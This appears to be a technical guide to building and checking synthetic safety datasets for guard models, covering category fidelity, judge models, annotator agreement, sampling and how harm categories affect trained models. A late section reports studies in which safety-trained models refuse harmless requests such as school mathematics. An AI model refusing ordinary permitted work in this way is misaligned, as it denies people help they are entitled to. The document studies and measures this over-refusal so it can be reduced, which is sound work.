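Publishing the refused instructions or rejected prompts could spread harmful material, but publishing only the counts is much less risky. The counts could still show which generator is most willing to write about a dangerous topic, so a developer may want to combine the figures for several generators or closely related leaves. Users of the dataset who saw in a log that 1,000 prompts came from 2,500 requests would still know to check whether severe prompts are missing.

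## Checking that a prompt belongs to its category

The prompts a generator writes may not match their instructions, and a refusal log won't show this because it counts only the prompts that weren't written. If a developer requests 100 prompts about insurance fraud and stores "insurance fraud" with each one, the label records only the request, and the text may be about something else.

A generator asked for prompts about insurance fraud may write about a neighbouring topic, such as fake invoices. It may write a harmless question, such as how insurers spot false claims. Or it may write a prompt that fits several categories, such as a request for help burning down a shop to collect the insurance, which is arson as well as fraud.

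A check must therefore determine whether the prompt is unsafe under the developer's policy and whether it fits the category it was generated for. The invoice prompt is unsafe but in the wrong category, and the question about false claims is on topic but harmless.

Category fidelity is the share of prompts that belong to the category they were generated for. In a harmful category, a prompt counts only if it is both unsafe and on topic. If 92% of the prompts are unsafe and 85% of the unsafe ones fit the category, fidelity is 0.92 × 0.85, or about 78%. Recording the two rates separately helps identify what to fix in the instruction. Too many harmless prompts suggest that it is vague about intent, while too many off-topic ones suggest that it is vague about the category's boundaries.

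For AEGIS2.0, Ghosh and colleagues had people label whole conversations as safe or unsafe. A guard model trained with those labels copied onto the responses had F1 scores of only 0.51 and 0.52 on two sets of responses. The scores were above 0.75 when the training labels came from other models that had judged each response separately. Many of the conversations labeled unsafe contained a harmful request and a polite refusal, so the copied label was wrong for the refusal. Labeling a synthetic prompt with the category named in its generation instruction carries a similar risk, because the prompt may not match the instruction.

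### How often people agree

Human annotation is the usual standard for other checks, but people disagree too. The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, according to Ji and colleagues. About 55% of their labels were "unsafe", so two people guessing at random in that proportion would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

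κ = (0.817 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) ≈ 0.63

For AEGIS2.0, 12 annotators reached about 74% agreement, with at least three labelling each item. Neither this figure nor the overall agreement rate for BeaverTails measures whether prompts belong to their categories. The BeaverTails workers judged each question together with its answer, and Ji and colleagues don't report agreement separately for each of their 14 categories.

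Their quality-control records show that the form of the question matters. The research team rejected every batch of annotations in the first two weeks. Switching from one overall judgment to a question per category, as described earlier, raised agreement with the researchers by about 15%. Agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months, though training and almost daily discussions probably also helped.

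Some disagreement arises because the text gives too little context to decide. AEGIS2.0 let annotators label such examples "Needs Caution", and this was the majority label for 3,840 of 29,048 examples, or 13%. The share of unsafe examples in the dataset is 52% if these count as safe, as they did when Ghosh and colleagues trained their guards, and 65% if they count as unsafe.

A check on synthetic prompts needs a similar option. Without one, the annotator must label a dual-use prompt "safe" or "unsafe", and the developer can't distinguish a generator that writes harmless prompts from one that writes ambiguous ones.

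### Using a model as the judge

People can't read a million prompts, so most developers have a judge model check the full dataset and people check a sample. The judge's instructions should define every plausible category, including what it excludes. The judge should first decide whether the prompt is unsafe and then select the categories that fit, with "none of these" as an option.

It is better not to tell the judge which category a prompt was written for. A model asked "Is this insurance fraud?" may agree too readily, much as a human annotator may lean towards a suggested label. If there are thousands of leaf categories, the judge can't read every definition, but it can choose among the intended leaf, its siblings and a few similar leaves from other branches, listed in random order.

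*HaloGuard 1.0* adds a less direct check. A teacher model tries to justify each prompt's label in writing, and the pipeline flags the prompt if the model fails. This should catch obvious mistakes, but a capable model can write a plausible defence of many wrong labels, so the check seems weak for close cases.

The judge needs testing on prompts that people have labelled. In HaloGuard's Amharic pilot, described earlier, nearly all of the verifier's rejections were wrong, and the developers found out only because people had read the translations.

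An existing guard model is a cheaper judge, but it uses its own categories. In 2023, Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on answers from two Alpaca models. The tool's seven harm categories didn't cover terrorism, privacy violations, or drugs and weapons, and it flagged none of the answers on those topics. People, GPT-4 and the researchers' own classifier each flagged at least half of the question-answer pairs on the same topics. A developer who used the tool to check generated prompts would have concluded that the terrorism prompts were harmless.

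In the same test, Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, instead reacted strongly to particular words and flagged harmless answers to sexual questions. A judge like that would reject many benign counterparts, which contain alarming words by design.

Identifying the category is also harder than identifying harm. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues trained a classifier that was 93% accurate on safe versus unsafe but matched the annotators' exact set of categories only 71.3% of the time. Exact match is a strict measure, because one error among the 19 categories makes the whole answer count as wrong. If the errors were independent and equally common in every category, each yes-or-no decision would be about 98% accurate (0.713^(1/19) ≈ 0.982). A developer who needs only one main category per prompt can therefore expect accuracy above 71%.

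### Combining several judges

If two annotators are each right with probability r on a yes-or-no label, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²

The BeaverTails agreement rate of 81.68% corresponds to an r of about 90%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote among three such annotators would be right about 97% of the time. The gain is usually smaller because errors are rarely independent, as annotators tend to find the same prompts confusing.

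Ghosh and colleagues used a jury of three models, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B, to label responses. They took a majority vote on safety but kept every harm category that any model named. Suppose each model independently has a 20% chance of missing a category that applies and a 5% chance of adding one that doesn't.

| Rule for three judges | Misses a correct category | Adds a given wrong category |
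|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 20% | 5% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Union | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Taking the union of the judges' labels is useful for finding every risk in a text, but it is a poor way to measure fidelity, because a prompt that has drifted from the requested category still passes if any judge names that category. A majority vote is safer for measuring fidelity.

The choice of judges matters as much as their number. Ghosh and colleagues also considered Nemotron-4-340B, but its labels correlated strongly with those of both Mixtral and Mistral-NeMo, so it would have added little independent judgment. They chose the final jury by comparing its labels with WildGuard's on 2,000 examples. This comparison is quicker than collecting new human labels, but it favors judges that share WildGuard's mistakes.

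### Correcting the counts

A confusion matrix shows how the check classified the prompts from each instruction, with assigned categories as rows and the check's categories as columns. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 prompts to category A and 1,000 to category B, and the check places 20% of A's prompts in B and 5% of B's in A.

| Assigned category | Judged A | Judged B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
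| A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| B | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Corrected count | 850 | 1,150 | 2,000 |

Fidelity is 80% for A and 95% for B. In general, if n_i is the number of prompts assigned to category i and C_ij is the share of them that the check places in category j, the corrected count for j is

Σ_i n_i · C_ij

The developer planned an even split, but B has 35% more prompts than A. To bring A up to 1,000, the developer needs another 150 prompts that belong to it. At 80% fidelity, that means generating about 188 more prompts from A's instruction, and the other 38 or so will probably add to B's surplus. Rewriting the instruction first would be more efficient.

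A real matrix should also have columns for harmless prompts and for prompts that fit no listed category. Without them, the corrected counts include every prompt as a usable example of some harm.

The correction above assumes that the judge is right. Suppose people check a sample and find that the judge places 10% of true A prompts in B and 4% of true B prompts in A. If t is the true number of A prompts, then

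0.90t + 0.04(2,000 − t) = 850

which gives t ≈ 895, so the true split is about 895 to 1,105. Solving for t means dividing by 0.86, the difference between 0.90 and 0.04. If the judge misplaced 40% of the prompts in each direction, the divisor would be only 0.20, and any sampling error in the judged counts would grow fivefold. At that point, the developer needs a better judge or a merged category.

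Corrected counts can come from a sample, and they are enough for adjusting quotas. But they don't show which prompts are mislabeled, so to fix the labels, the judge has to check every prompt in the dataset.

### Dropping, moving or rewriting a prompt

Once the judge has found the misplaced prompts, the developer can handle them in several ways. The table continues the example, on the assumption that the judge is right.

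| Treatment | Prompts in A | Prompts in B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 800 | 950 |
| Move them to the category they fit | 850 | 1,150 |
| Rewrite them to fit the original category | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The judge in *HaloGuard 1.0* rewrites prompts that drift from their category, and the pipeline records the changes in an audit log. The pipeline skips batches that contain encoded text, because the judge can't decode it.

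Rewriting drifted prompts has an advantage over dropping them when a leaf is small. If five of a leaf's 12 prompts have drifted and are dropped, only seven remain, and replacements may drift in the same way. Rewriting keeps all 12, and a light edit also preserves whatever was unusual about the original's format or tone.

A judge that rewrites prompts risks becoming a second generator. In the example, it would wholly or partly write 250 of the 2,000 prompts. The data would then reflect the judge's writing patterns, and its rewrites may move prompts towards the most typical reading of the definition. A drifting prompt is often close to the border with another category, where examples are most useful for training a guard, and a rewrite could replace it with another ordinary case.

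A rewrite can also spoil a pair if the judge edits the harmful prompt and removes words it shared with its benign counterpart, because those words then become a clue to the label again. Someone should therefore check both prompts after either one changes.

If the judge rewrites prompts until they pass its own test, fidelity measured by the same judge will be close to 100%, whatever the quality of the rewrites. A useful record therefore includes the fidelity before rewriting, the share of prompts rewritten in each leaf, and the results of a separate human check on the rewrites.

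When these logs show that the harmless side of a policy repeatedly drifts into usable instructions for harm, HaloGuard treats the drift as a sign that the policy or its generation instruction is faulty. The same reasoning applies to drift between categories. If the judge has to rewrite 40% of a leaf's prompts, for example, it is better to fix the instruction and generate the leaf again.

### How many prompts people need to read

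To estimate fidelity f to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a person needs to check about

n = 3.84 · f(1 − f) / d²

randomly chosen prompts. The number depends on the fidelity, which the developer has to guess in advance or estimate from a small pilot.

| Expected fidelity | Within 3 percentage points | Within 5 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 203 | 73 |
| 90% | 385 | 139 |
| 80% | 683 | 246 |
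| 50% | 1,068 | 385 |

These numbers hardly depend on the size of the dataset if the dataset is much larger than the sample. About 400 prompts are enough to estimate an overall fidelity near 90%, whether the dataset contains 30,000 prompts or a million. For a single category of 1,000 prompts, the 385 in the table falls to about 280, because the sample covers a large share of the category.

Annotation projects often check a fixed percentage instead. Ji and colleagues sampled at least 10% of each batch for BeaverTails and required 90% agreement to accept it. The AEGIS2.0 project leads re-evaluated 15 of every 100 questions. This method is easy to organise and suits catching careless work as it arrives, but it works poorly for measuring fidelity by category because small categories get few checks. A 10% sample has 100 prompts in a 1,000-prompt category but only five in a 50-prompt leaf.

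A pass mark also needs a large enough sample. If a batch has a true agreement rate of 88%, a random sample of 100 prompts will still reach 90% about a third of the time.

Rare leaves need their own sample because a random sample of the whole dataset will often miss them. Suppose 15,000 prompts are spread over 279 leaves, and one leaf has 50 of them. A sample of 400 will include one or two prompts from that leaf on average, and it will include none about a quarter of the time. Even if none of the leaf's prompts belonged there, overall fidelity would fall by only a third of a percentage point.

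Measuring every leaf to within 5 percentage points would mean reading nearly all the prompts. A faster plan is to read ten from each leaf, or 2,790 in all, and investigate any leaf with at least three wrong. This would catch about 95% of the leaves where half the prompts are wrong. It would also flag about 7% of the leaves where only 10% are wrong, so at most 20 of these would need rereading. At 20 seconds per prompt, the first pass takes about 16 hours.

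Ten correct prompts don't prove that a leaf is good. If a quarter of a leaf's prompts are wrong, a random sample of ten will still contain no errors about 6% of the time. For the most serious leaves, such as those on chemical weapons, reading every prompt is reasonable. To combine the results into one overall figure, the developer should weight each leaf's result by the leaf's size, since the sample deliberately overrepresents small leaves.

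### When one model family writes and judges the data

A generator and a judge from the same model family have probably learned from similar text and had similar safety training. If the generator treats legal tax avoidance as fraud, the judge may well do the same. They then agree on the wrong label, which inflates the reported fidelity. Unrelated models can also make the same mistake if both receive the same badly written definition.

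AEGIS2.0 came close to this arrangement. Mistral-7B wrote most of the responses, and two of the three jurors, Mixtral and Mistral-NeMo, were also Mistral models, so they could outvote Gemma. This doesn't show that their labels were biased, and the comparison with WildGuard provided some outside control, but a jury from three different developers would have been better.

A developer can test for circularity with prompts from two generators, only one of which belongs to the judge's family. Suppose human readers find 85% fidelity in both sets, but the judge's labels give 95% for the related generator and 85% for the other. The extra 10 points are then probably due to tendencies the judge and the related generator share. Human labels are essential because they show whether the related generator wrote better prompts.

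The choice of rulebook can also make the check circular. *HaloGuard 1.0* reviews 1,420 cases in which the guard disagreed with public benchmarks, using HaloGuard's own constitution as the standard. It classifies 51.5% as benchmark labelling errors, 45.6% as mistakes by the guard, and 2.9% as unclear. By this standard, the benchmark was wrong in 77% of the cases where it labelled a prompt harmful and the guard labelled it safe, but in only 3% of the cases where the labels were reversed.

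Many of the published examples are convincing. A request for a joke about men or for 20 ways of saying "I hate you" doesn't seem harmful. Under the constitution, a Spanish request about "stalking" photos on Facebook counts as viewing public pictures, but the BeaverTails definition of privacy violation includes stalking, so an annotator using that scheme could reasonably choose "unsafe". The review shows how well the guard follows its developers' policy, but people who disagree with the policy needn't accept the corrected scores.

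The review also covered only cases where the guard and the benchmark disagreed. After the corrections, the smaller guard's rate of missed harms fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its developers call the corrected results conservative because they didn't review every failure. But if the guard and the benchmark had both labeled a harmless joke unsafe, that would still count as a success. Checking a random sample of agreements would show how often this happens. For the same reason, a developer generating data should have people read some of the prompts that the judge accepted as well as those it rejected.

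### Prompts with several labels

When categories overlap, whether a prompt counts as belonging to its category depends on the counting rule. The rules for neighbouring classes described earlier settle some cases, but other prompts fit two definitions equally well. A prompt about embezzlement, for example, could belong to either economic crime or white-collar crime. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between these two categories, and they observed that finer categories were harder to keep separate.

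Suppose an instruction for hate speech produces 100 prompts, of which 70 are only hateful, 20 are both hateful and violent, and ten are only violent. Fidelity is 90% if a prompt has to fit the requested category and 70% if it must also fit no other. To count prompts by category, the developer could split each mixed prompt equally between the two, which gives 80 for hate speech and 20 for violence and keeps the total at 100. Counting each mixed prompt fully in both categories gives 90 and 30, for a total of 120.

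The looser rule suits most fidelity checks, because a prompt that contains both violence and hate speech still satisfies an instruction to write hate speech. Splitting the prompts between categories is better for quotas because it avoids counting the same text twice. The developer should state which rule was used next to the figure.

Published accuracy figures can depend heavily on what counts as a correct prediction. Ghosh and colleagues report category accuracy of up to 94% for their guards, but they count a prediction as correct if it falls within the same broad theme as the true label. On OpenAI's test data, for example, they accept "profanity" for sexual, hateful or harassing text. This is a fair test of whether the guard gives a roughly suitable reason, but it provides little evidence that the guard can separate neighbouring categories.

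AEGIS2.0 annotators had to choose the smallest set of categories that described the text. This is a good rule for a judge model too, because if the judge lists many vaguely relevant categories, nearly any prompt will match the one requested. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives each training example one primary label, although the finished guard can output several. A developer can store the requested category, the judge's main category and any others the judge assigns in separate fields, and decide later which ones to use.

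Ji and colleagues found that a question-answer pair with several harm labels wasn't necessarily worse than a pair with one, so the number of labels is a poor measure of severity. They also trained chat models with a penalty based on scores from 14 category classifiers. One model was trained on the average score, which can be low even when the answer is seriously harmful in one category, and another on the highest score. The model trained on the highest score beat the original model on harmlessness 64.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the model trained on the average.

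### When the training target is only a refusal

If a chat model learns the same short refusal for every harmful prompt, putting a harmful prompt in the wrong category doesn't change its training target. It also doesn't change the label for a guard model that learns only "safe" or "unsafe". Labeling a harmless prompt unsafe does far more damage, because it teaches the model to refuse something it should answer.

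Suppose that of 1,000 prompts labeled as fraud, 200 belong to other harmful categories and 50 are harmless. Only the 50 harmless prompts have the wrong target response, so if there is time to improve just one check, it should be the check for harm, even though category errors are four times as common.

Category errors affect which topics the model is trained on, even when every refusal is correct. If most prompts requested under "elder fraud" are actually about phishing, the model gets extra practice with phishing and little with elder fraud, and this gap doesn't show up in the category counts.

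Correct categories matter much more when different categories call for different responses. If the pipeline uses the stored category to choose a response template, a self-harm prompt stored under violence could get a curt refusal instead of an offer of support. A developer who chooses templates this way should check the category of every prompt that might involve self-harm, even if checking a sample is enough for fraud prompts.

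## What the choice of categories changes in the trained model

A missing harm category matters only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to refuse requests about weapons, drugs and burglary but includes no prompts about insurance fraud.

The model may refuse to help with insurance fraud even if no subcategory covers it. Its pretraining data already includes a lot of web text about crime, and safety training may mostly teach it to refuse harmful requests in general. If refusal generalizes this easily, dividing fraud into 50 subcategories adds little. But it may generalize only partly. The model would then be reliable on the topics in its safety training data and on similar ones, but less reliable on topics the subcategories leave out.

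### Training with a topic left out

The most direct test is to remove a topic from the training data and see whether the model still recognises it. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, using a small guard model that labels prompts safe or unsafe and marks the words that explain each label. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, the dataset built for WildGuard, and another on the same data without any examples of four randomly chosen topics. The table gives the F1 scores on those topics.

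| Topic | Topic in training data | Topic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

The guard detected three topics almost as well when they were left out of its training data, but not copyright. If each score covers only unsafe prompts, there can be no false alarms, and F1 = 2r/(1 + r), where r is the share of prompts the guard catches. On that assumption, the guard caught about 77% of the copyright prompts with the topic in its training data and 45% without it. Islam and Surdeanu call the lower score reasonable for an unseen topic, but a guard that misses more than half of these prompts is a weak copyright filter.

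Similar topics in the remaining data probably explain part of the pattern. When the researchers removed disinformation, the data still included a separate topic on material harm from misinformation, but copyright has no similar topic. A request for the full text of a novel is a problem because somebody owns the text, and the request needn't be worded like a threat or a scam.

The experiment tested one guard with one random choice of omitted topics, and omitting them also made the training set smaller. Omitting a whole topic is also a harsher test than omitting a single leaf category. A guard trained without prompts about fake charities has usually still been trained on phishing and romance scams, so it should generally handle a missing leaf better than a missing topic. It could still do as poorly on a leaf with its own technical vocabulary as the tested guard did on copyright.

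A guard model may flag an unfamiliar harm without recognising that it belongs to a new category. *ProGuard* (2025) randomly removed half the categories from each benchmark's list and tested whether guard models could tell if unsafe content belonged to one of the remaining categories. Most models struggled, though they might still have blocked the content. A developer therefore can't rely on a guard's category labels to find what the taxonomy lacks.

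### Shared and category-specific harm signals

Some evidence for carry-over comes from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on activations to predict harmful responses before the model had written anything. Given one harmful and one benign example at random, the classifier scored the harmful one higher more than 90% of the time in every model family they tested. This suggests that the activations for different harmful prompts have much in common. But when Goel and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ordinary instructions with no harmful content, it became more harmful in several of 11 categories, so safety may not be equally robust in all of them.

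*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, September 2026) examined what remains in each category after the shared signal is removed. The researchers used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and CatQA's 11 categories, each with five subcategories. For every category, they built 100 pairs of prompts, 20 per subcategory. Each pair matched a harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one, such as a plan for growing cannabis in a hidden indoor operation and a plan for growing tomatoes in one. They built another 100 pairs from all the categories together. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

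For each category c, they subtracted the average activations for the harmless prompts from those for the harmful ones. The result is a vector, v_c. The mixed set gives a general harm vector in the same way, and g is that vector scaled to length 1. The part specific to the category, which Park and colleagues call the category residual, is

r_c = v_c − (v_c · g) g

If the general vector points east and the fraud vector goes three steps east and one step north, the residual is the one step north.

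The researchers then added each residual to the activations for harmless instructions and asked the model whether each instruction could cause harm. The residual for hate, harassment and violence often changed the answer to yes, as did the one for adult content. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. Those for the other five categories, which include fraud and malware, had little or no effect. The order of the categories by size of effect was nearly the same in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97.

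The residuals could also make a model refuse harmless instructions, but this effect was less consistent across models, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. In the Qwen model, the hate residual raised the share of instructions judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but led to refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The illegal-activity residual raised that share by only 5.1 points but led to refusals in 7.1% of cases. A model can therefore classify a request as harmful and still answer it, so prompts from a category may help teach refusal even when the model already detects the harm.

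These results are consistent with partial carry-over. The fraud signal seems to be mostly general harm plus the topic, while hate and adult content have their own harm signals. The separation is incomplete, because most residuals also increased the general harm signal in the model's later layers.

The study provides little evidence about subcategories, however, because Park and colleagues used them only to spread the prompts evenly and didn't calculate a separate vector for each of the 55. They also didn't train a model with a category left out, so a weak fraud residual doesn't prove that a model would learn to refuse fraud requests from prompts in other categories. The limitations they list include using a single taxonomy and detecting refusals by fixed phrases.

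### Balanced and unbalanced data of equal size

If refusal carries over well from one harm category to another, covering the categories evenly in the training prompts should matter little. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 50 to 1,000 safety examples. A language model first labelled a pool of 2,483 safety examples using a published taxonomy, and the researchers then drew from the pool either at random or evenly across harm categories.

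The table shows results on two sets of harmful prompts. The harm score rates responses to the BeaverTails test prompts on a scale from 0 to 4. The percentages are the share of SALAD-Bench attack prompts that drew an unsafe response.

| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced | Unsafe responses, random | Unsafe responses, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 50.7% | 49.5% |
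| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 27.4% | 23.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 14.4% | 13.3% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.4% |

Balance helped most at 150 examples, where it lowered the harm score by 0.16, though even there the margins of error for the two methods overlap slightly. Adding another 100 random examples lowered the score by 0.53, more than three times as much. With a small budget, balance is worth having because it takes little effort, but it can't make up for a shortage of examples.

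The effect may fade partly because the two samples become more alike. At 1,000 examples, each method uses about 40% of the pool, and the small categories may run out before they reach an equal share. A more imbalanced pool could give a different result.

Pham and colleagues report averages over all categories, so their results don't show whether balancing the dataset helped the rare ones. Helping rare categories is the main reason to balance a dataset, and an improvement in a category with few test prompts would hardly change the average.

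### A longer category list in AEGIS2.0

Ghosh and colleagues made one of the few published comparisons between a shorter and a longer taxonomy. AEGIS2.0 began with 12 core categories. When none fitted, annotators could choose "Other" and describe the harm in their own words. The researchers later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, including fraud, malware, copyright and unauthorized advice.

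They trained guard models based on Llama 3.1 8B with the core list and with the expanded list, and averaged the F1 scores over three runs.

| Test data | Core categories | Expanded taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 0.789 | 0.759 |
| WildGuard prompts | 0.816 | 0.833 |
| WildGuard responses | 0.753 | 0.771 |
| XSTest responses | 0.789 | 0.847 |
| Average | 0.787 | 0.803 |

The expanded taxonomy raised the average by 0.016, but nearly all of that came from the XSTest responses. Without them, the average rose from 0.786 to 0.788. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the improvement to harms in WildGuard's data, such as phishing and malware, that the core taxonomy doesn't cover. But the score on OpenAI's prompts fell with the expanded taxonomy.

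Ghosh and colleagues describe the change as adding categories to the guard's instruction template. The training conversations seem to have stayed the same, so the results are better evidence about the effect of naming harms for a guard than about the effect of collecting new examples of them, such as prompts generated from finer categories.

Developers can also add new categories after training to a guard that reads its category list. Ghosh and colleagues added four categories (financial, legal and medical advice, and requests for explicit images), and the guard's F1 scores ranged from 0.70 for the images to 0.90 for medical advice. Training on extra dialogues about staying on topic raised all four scores, to between 0.75 and 0.94. A developer can therefore partly fill a gap by describing the missing category. But the expanded taxonomy already included unauthorized advice, so the three advice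 categories weren't entirely new.

### Why HaloGuard's scores don't settle the question

The 0.8-billion-parameter guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* had an average F1 score of 90.9 across seven public benchmarks, and the 4-billion-parameter guard averaged 92.0. The smaller model's average was higher than that of every competing open guard in the comparison, including some with up to 27 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Other groups built these benchmarks with their own taxonomies, so the scores don't only measure performance on HaloGuard's own categories.

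HaloGuard's result shows that a pipeline with 2,940 subcategories can produce a strong guard model. But HaloGuard differs from its competitors in several other ways, so it is unclear how much the subcategories contributed.

One possible explanation for HaloGuard's lead is the size of its corpus, which has 1,259,451 records. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guards on samples of different sizes from the same dataset and found little improvement beyond 5,000 examples. Size may therefore explain little of the lead, although a more varied corpus could keep producing gains past that point.

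HaloGuard also pairs every harmful subcategory with benign counterparts, which could lower false alarms even with a much coarser taxonomy. Its training data cover 46 languages and include disguised versions of many prompts. It is built on Qwen3.5, while the older guards use other base models. Model size alone also makes some difference. With the same taxonomy, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 1.1 points higher than the smaller one.

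Separating these effects would take the controlled comparison of coarse and fine taxonomies described earlier.

### Over-refusal from harmless wording

Carry-over can also cause unwanted refusals of harmless requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as asking for help and making a video. Safety training pairs the entire request with a refusal, so the model may learn to associate those parts with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless wording a refusal trigger.

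One test of the idea used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from training prompts and keep the rest. A Llama 3 model without refusal training refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning only on harmful prompts with refusals, it refused all the rewrites. When ordinary instructions received 80% of the weight in training, it still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser rewrites that dropped many of the original details, so refusals were more common for prompts that stayed close to the harmful ones.

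The researchers then compared two sets of benign training data, one of about 22,000 general instructions and the other of 248 harmless prompts made from the triggers. Every row of the table except the last shows how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general instructions | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0% | 96% | 1% |
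| Database queries | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| General chat | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | 17% | nearly 100% | 59% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched prompts reduced over-refusal much more than the general instructions did, despite being far fewer. But they also weakened the model's defence, which let through 8% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests instead of 1%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, and refusing 96% of school mathematics problems would be extraordinary for a released chat model, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than its size.

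Closely matching benign prompts to harmful ones seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the matched benign prompts with looser rewrites, refusals in general chat rose from 21% to 55–60%. This supports writing benign prompts that share the harmful prompts' wording, rather than adding whatever harmless text is available.

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that benign data greatly reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same. Increasing the number of safety examples from 100 to 1,000 made attacks less successful but slightly increased over-refusal. Pham and colleagues also saw more over-refusal as they added safety examples.

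None of these experiments varies the number of harmful categories while keeping the number of prompts fixed. Even so, adding categories without benign counterparts is likely to make over-refusal worse, because each new topic adds its own harmless words, which the model could learn to associate with refusal.

If the total number of harmful prompts is fixed, a finer taxonomy would have fewer of them per leaf category, so the model might associate each category's words with refusal less strongly. But it would associate more words with refusal, and could start refusing a wider range of ordinary requests. A developer who can't produce benign counterparts for 2,000 leaf categories may be better off with 200 that have them.

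### When the test shares the taxonomy

A test set built from the training taxonomy can't reveal what that taxonomy leaves out. The GUISE taxonomy described earlier has no group for religion under hate. A guard trained on half the GUISE prompts and tested on the other half could get a perfect score without being tested on a single prompt about religious hatred.

*AprielGuard* chose its taxonomy partly because benchmarks were available, which is a sensible reason because benchmarks make results easier to compare. But a benchmark built on the same categories would have the same gaps as the training data.

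Guards also tend to do better on test data made by their own developers. On AEGIS2.0's test prompts, the guard from Ghosh and colleagues had an F1 score of 0.868, compared with 0.819 for WildGuard. On WildGuard's prompts, WildGuard led by 0.889 to 0.821. Islam and Surdeanu found a similar gap when they trained the same 304-million-parameter model separately on each dataset. The model scored 6 points lower on AEGIS2.0's test prompts, and almost 9 points lower on WildGuard's, when it was trained on the other dataset. Taxonomy is only one possible cause, because the datasets also differ in writing style and in the threshold for labeling content unsafe.

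*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that its guard ranked third of 35 across 19 groups of tests, but fifth without the three groups its own team had built. The developers also found that at least 21% of the AEGIS2.0 test prompts overlapped with their English training data, so even a public benchmark may not be independent.

Pham and colleagues measured harm with BeaverTails and also tested their models on SALAD-Bench, where the balanced data again did better at 150 examples. Testing on a second taxonomy is a useful check on any result.

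Even if the test set covers the right topics, an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a fraud test has 20 leaves with 50 harmful prompts each, and two guards get these results:

| | Caught in each of 19 leaves | Caught in the elder-fraud leaf | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 920 of 1,000 |
| Guard B | 48 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 920 of 1,000 |

Both guards catch 92% of the fraud prompts, but Guard B misses 84% of the elder fraud prompts. An average over 12 broad categories would also hide this failure.

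Real guard models also perform better on some topics than others. Islam and Surdeanu's smaller guard had an overall F1 score of 86.9 on WildGuardMix, but its scores by topic ranged from 77.4 for social stereotypes to 100 for toxic language and hate speech.

Reporting scores for the worst leaves next to the average would help. Ten prompts per leaf are enough to spot a failure as large as Guard B's, because a guard that catches 16% of prompts will almost never catch six out of ten. Detecting smaller differences takes more prompts. A developer should also retest the worst leaves, since some will look bad by chance.

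To look for harms outside the tree, a developer needs prompts from elsewhere, such as user logs or a dataset with a different taxonomy. A judge can sort these prompts into the existing leaves, and people can check the ones that fit none. If the guard misses a much larger share of the prompts that fit no leaf than of the rest, the developer has good candidates for new leaves, although some unusual prompts will be difficult for any guard.
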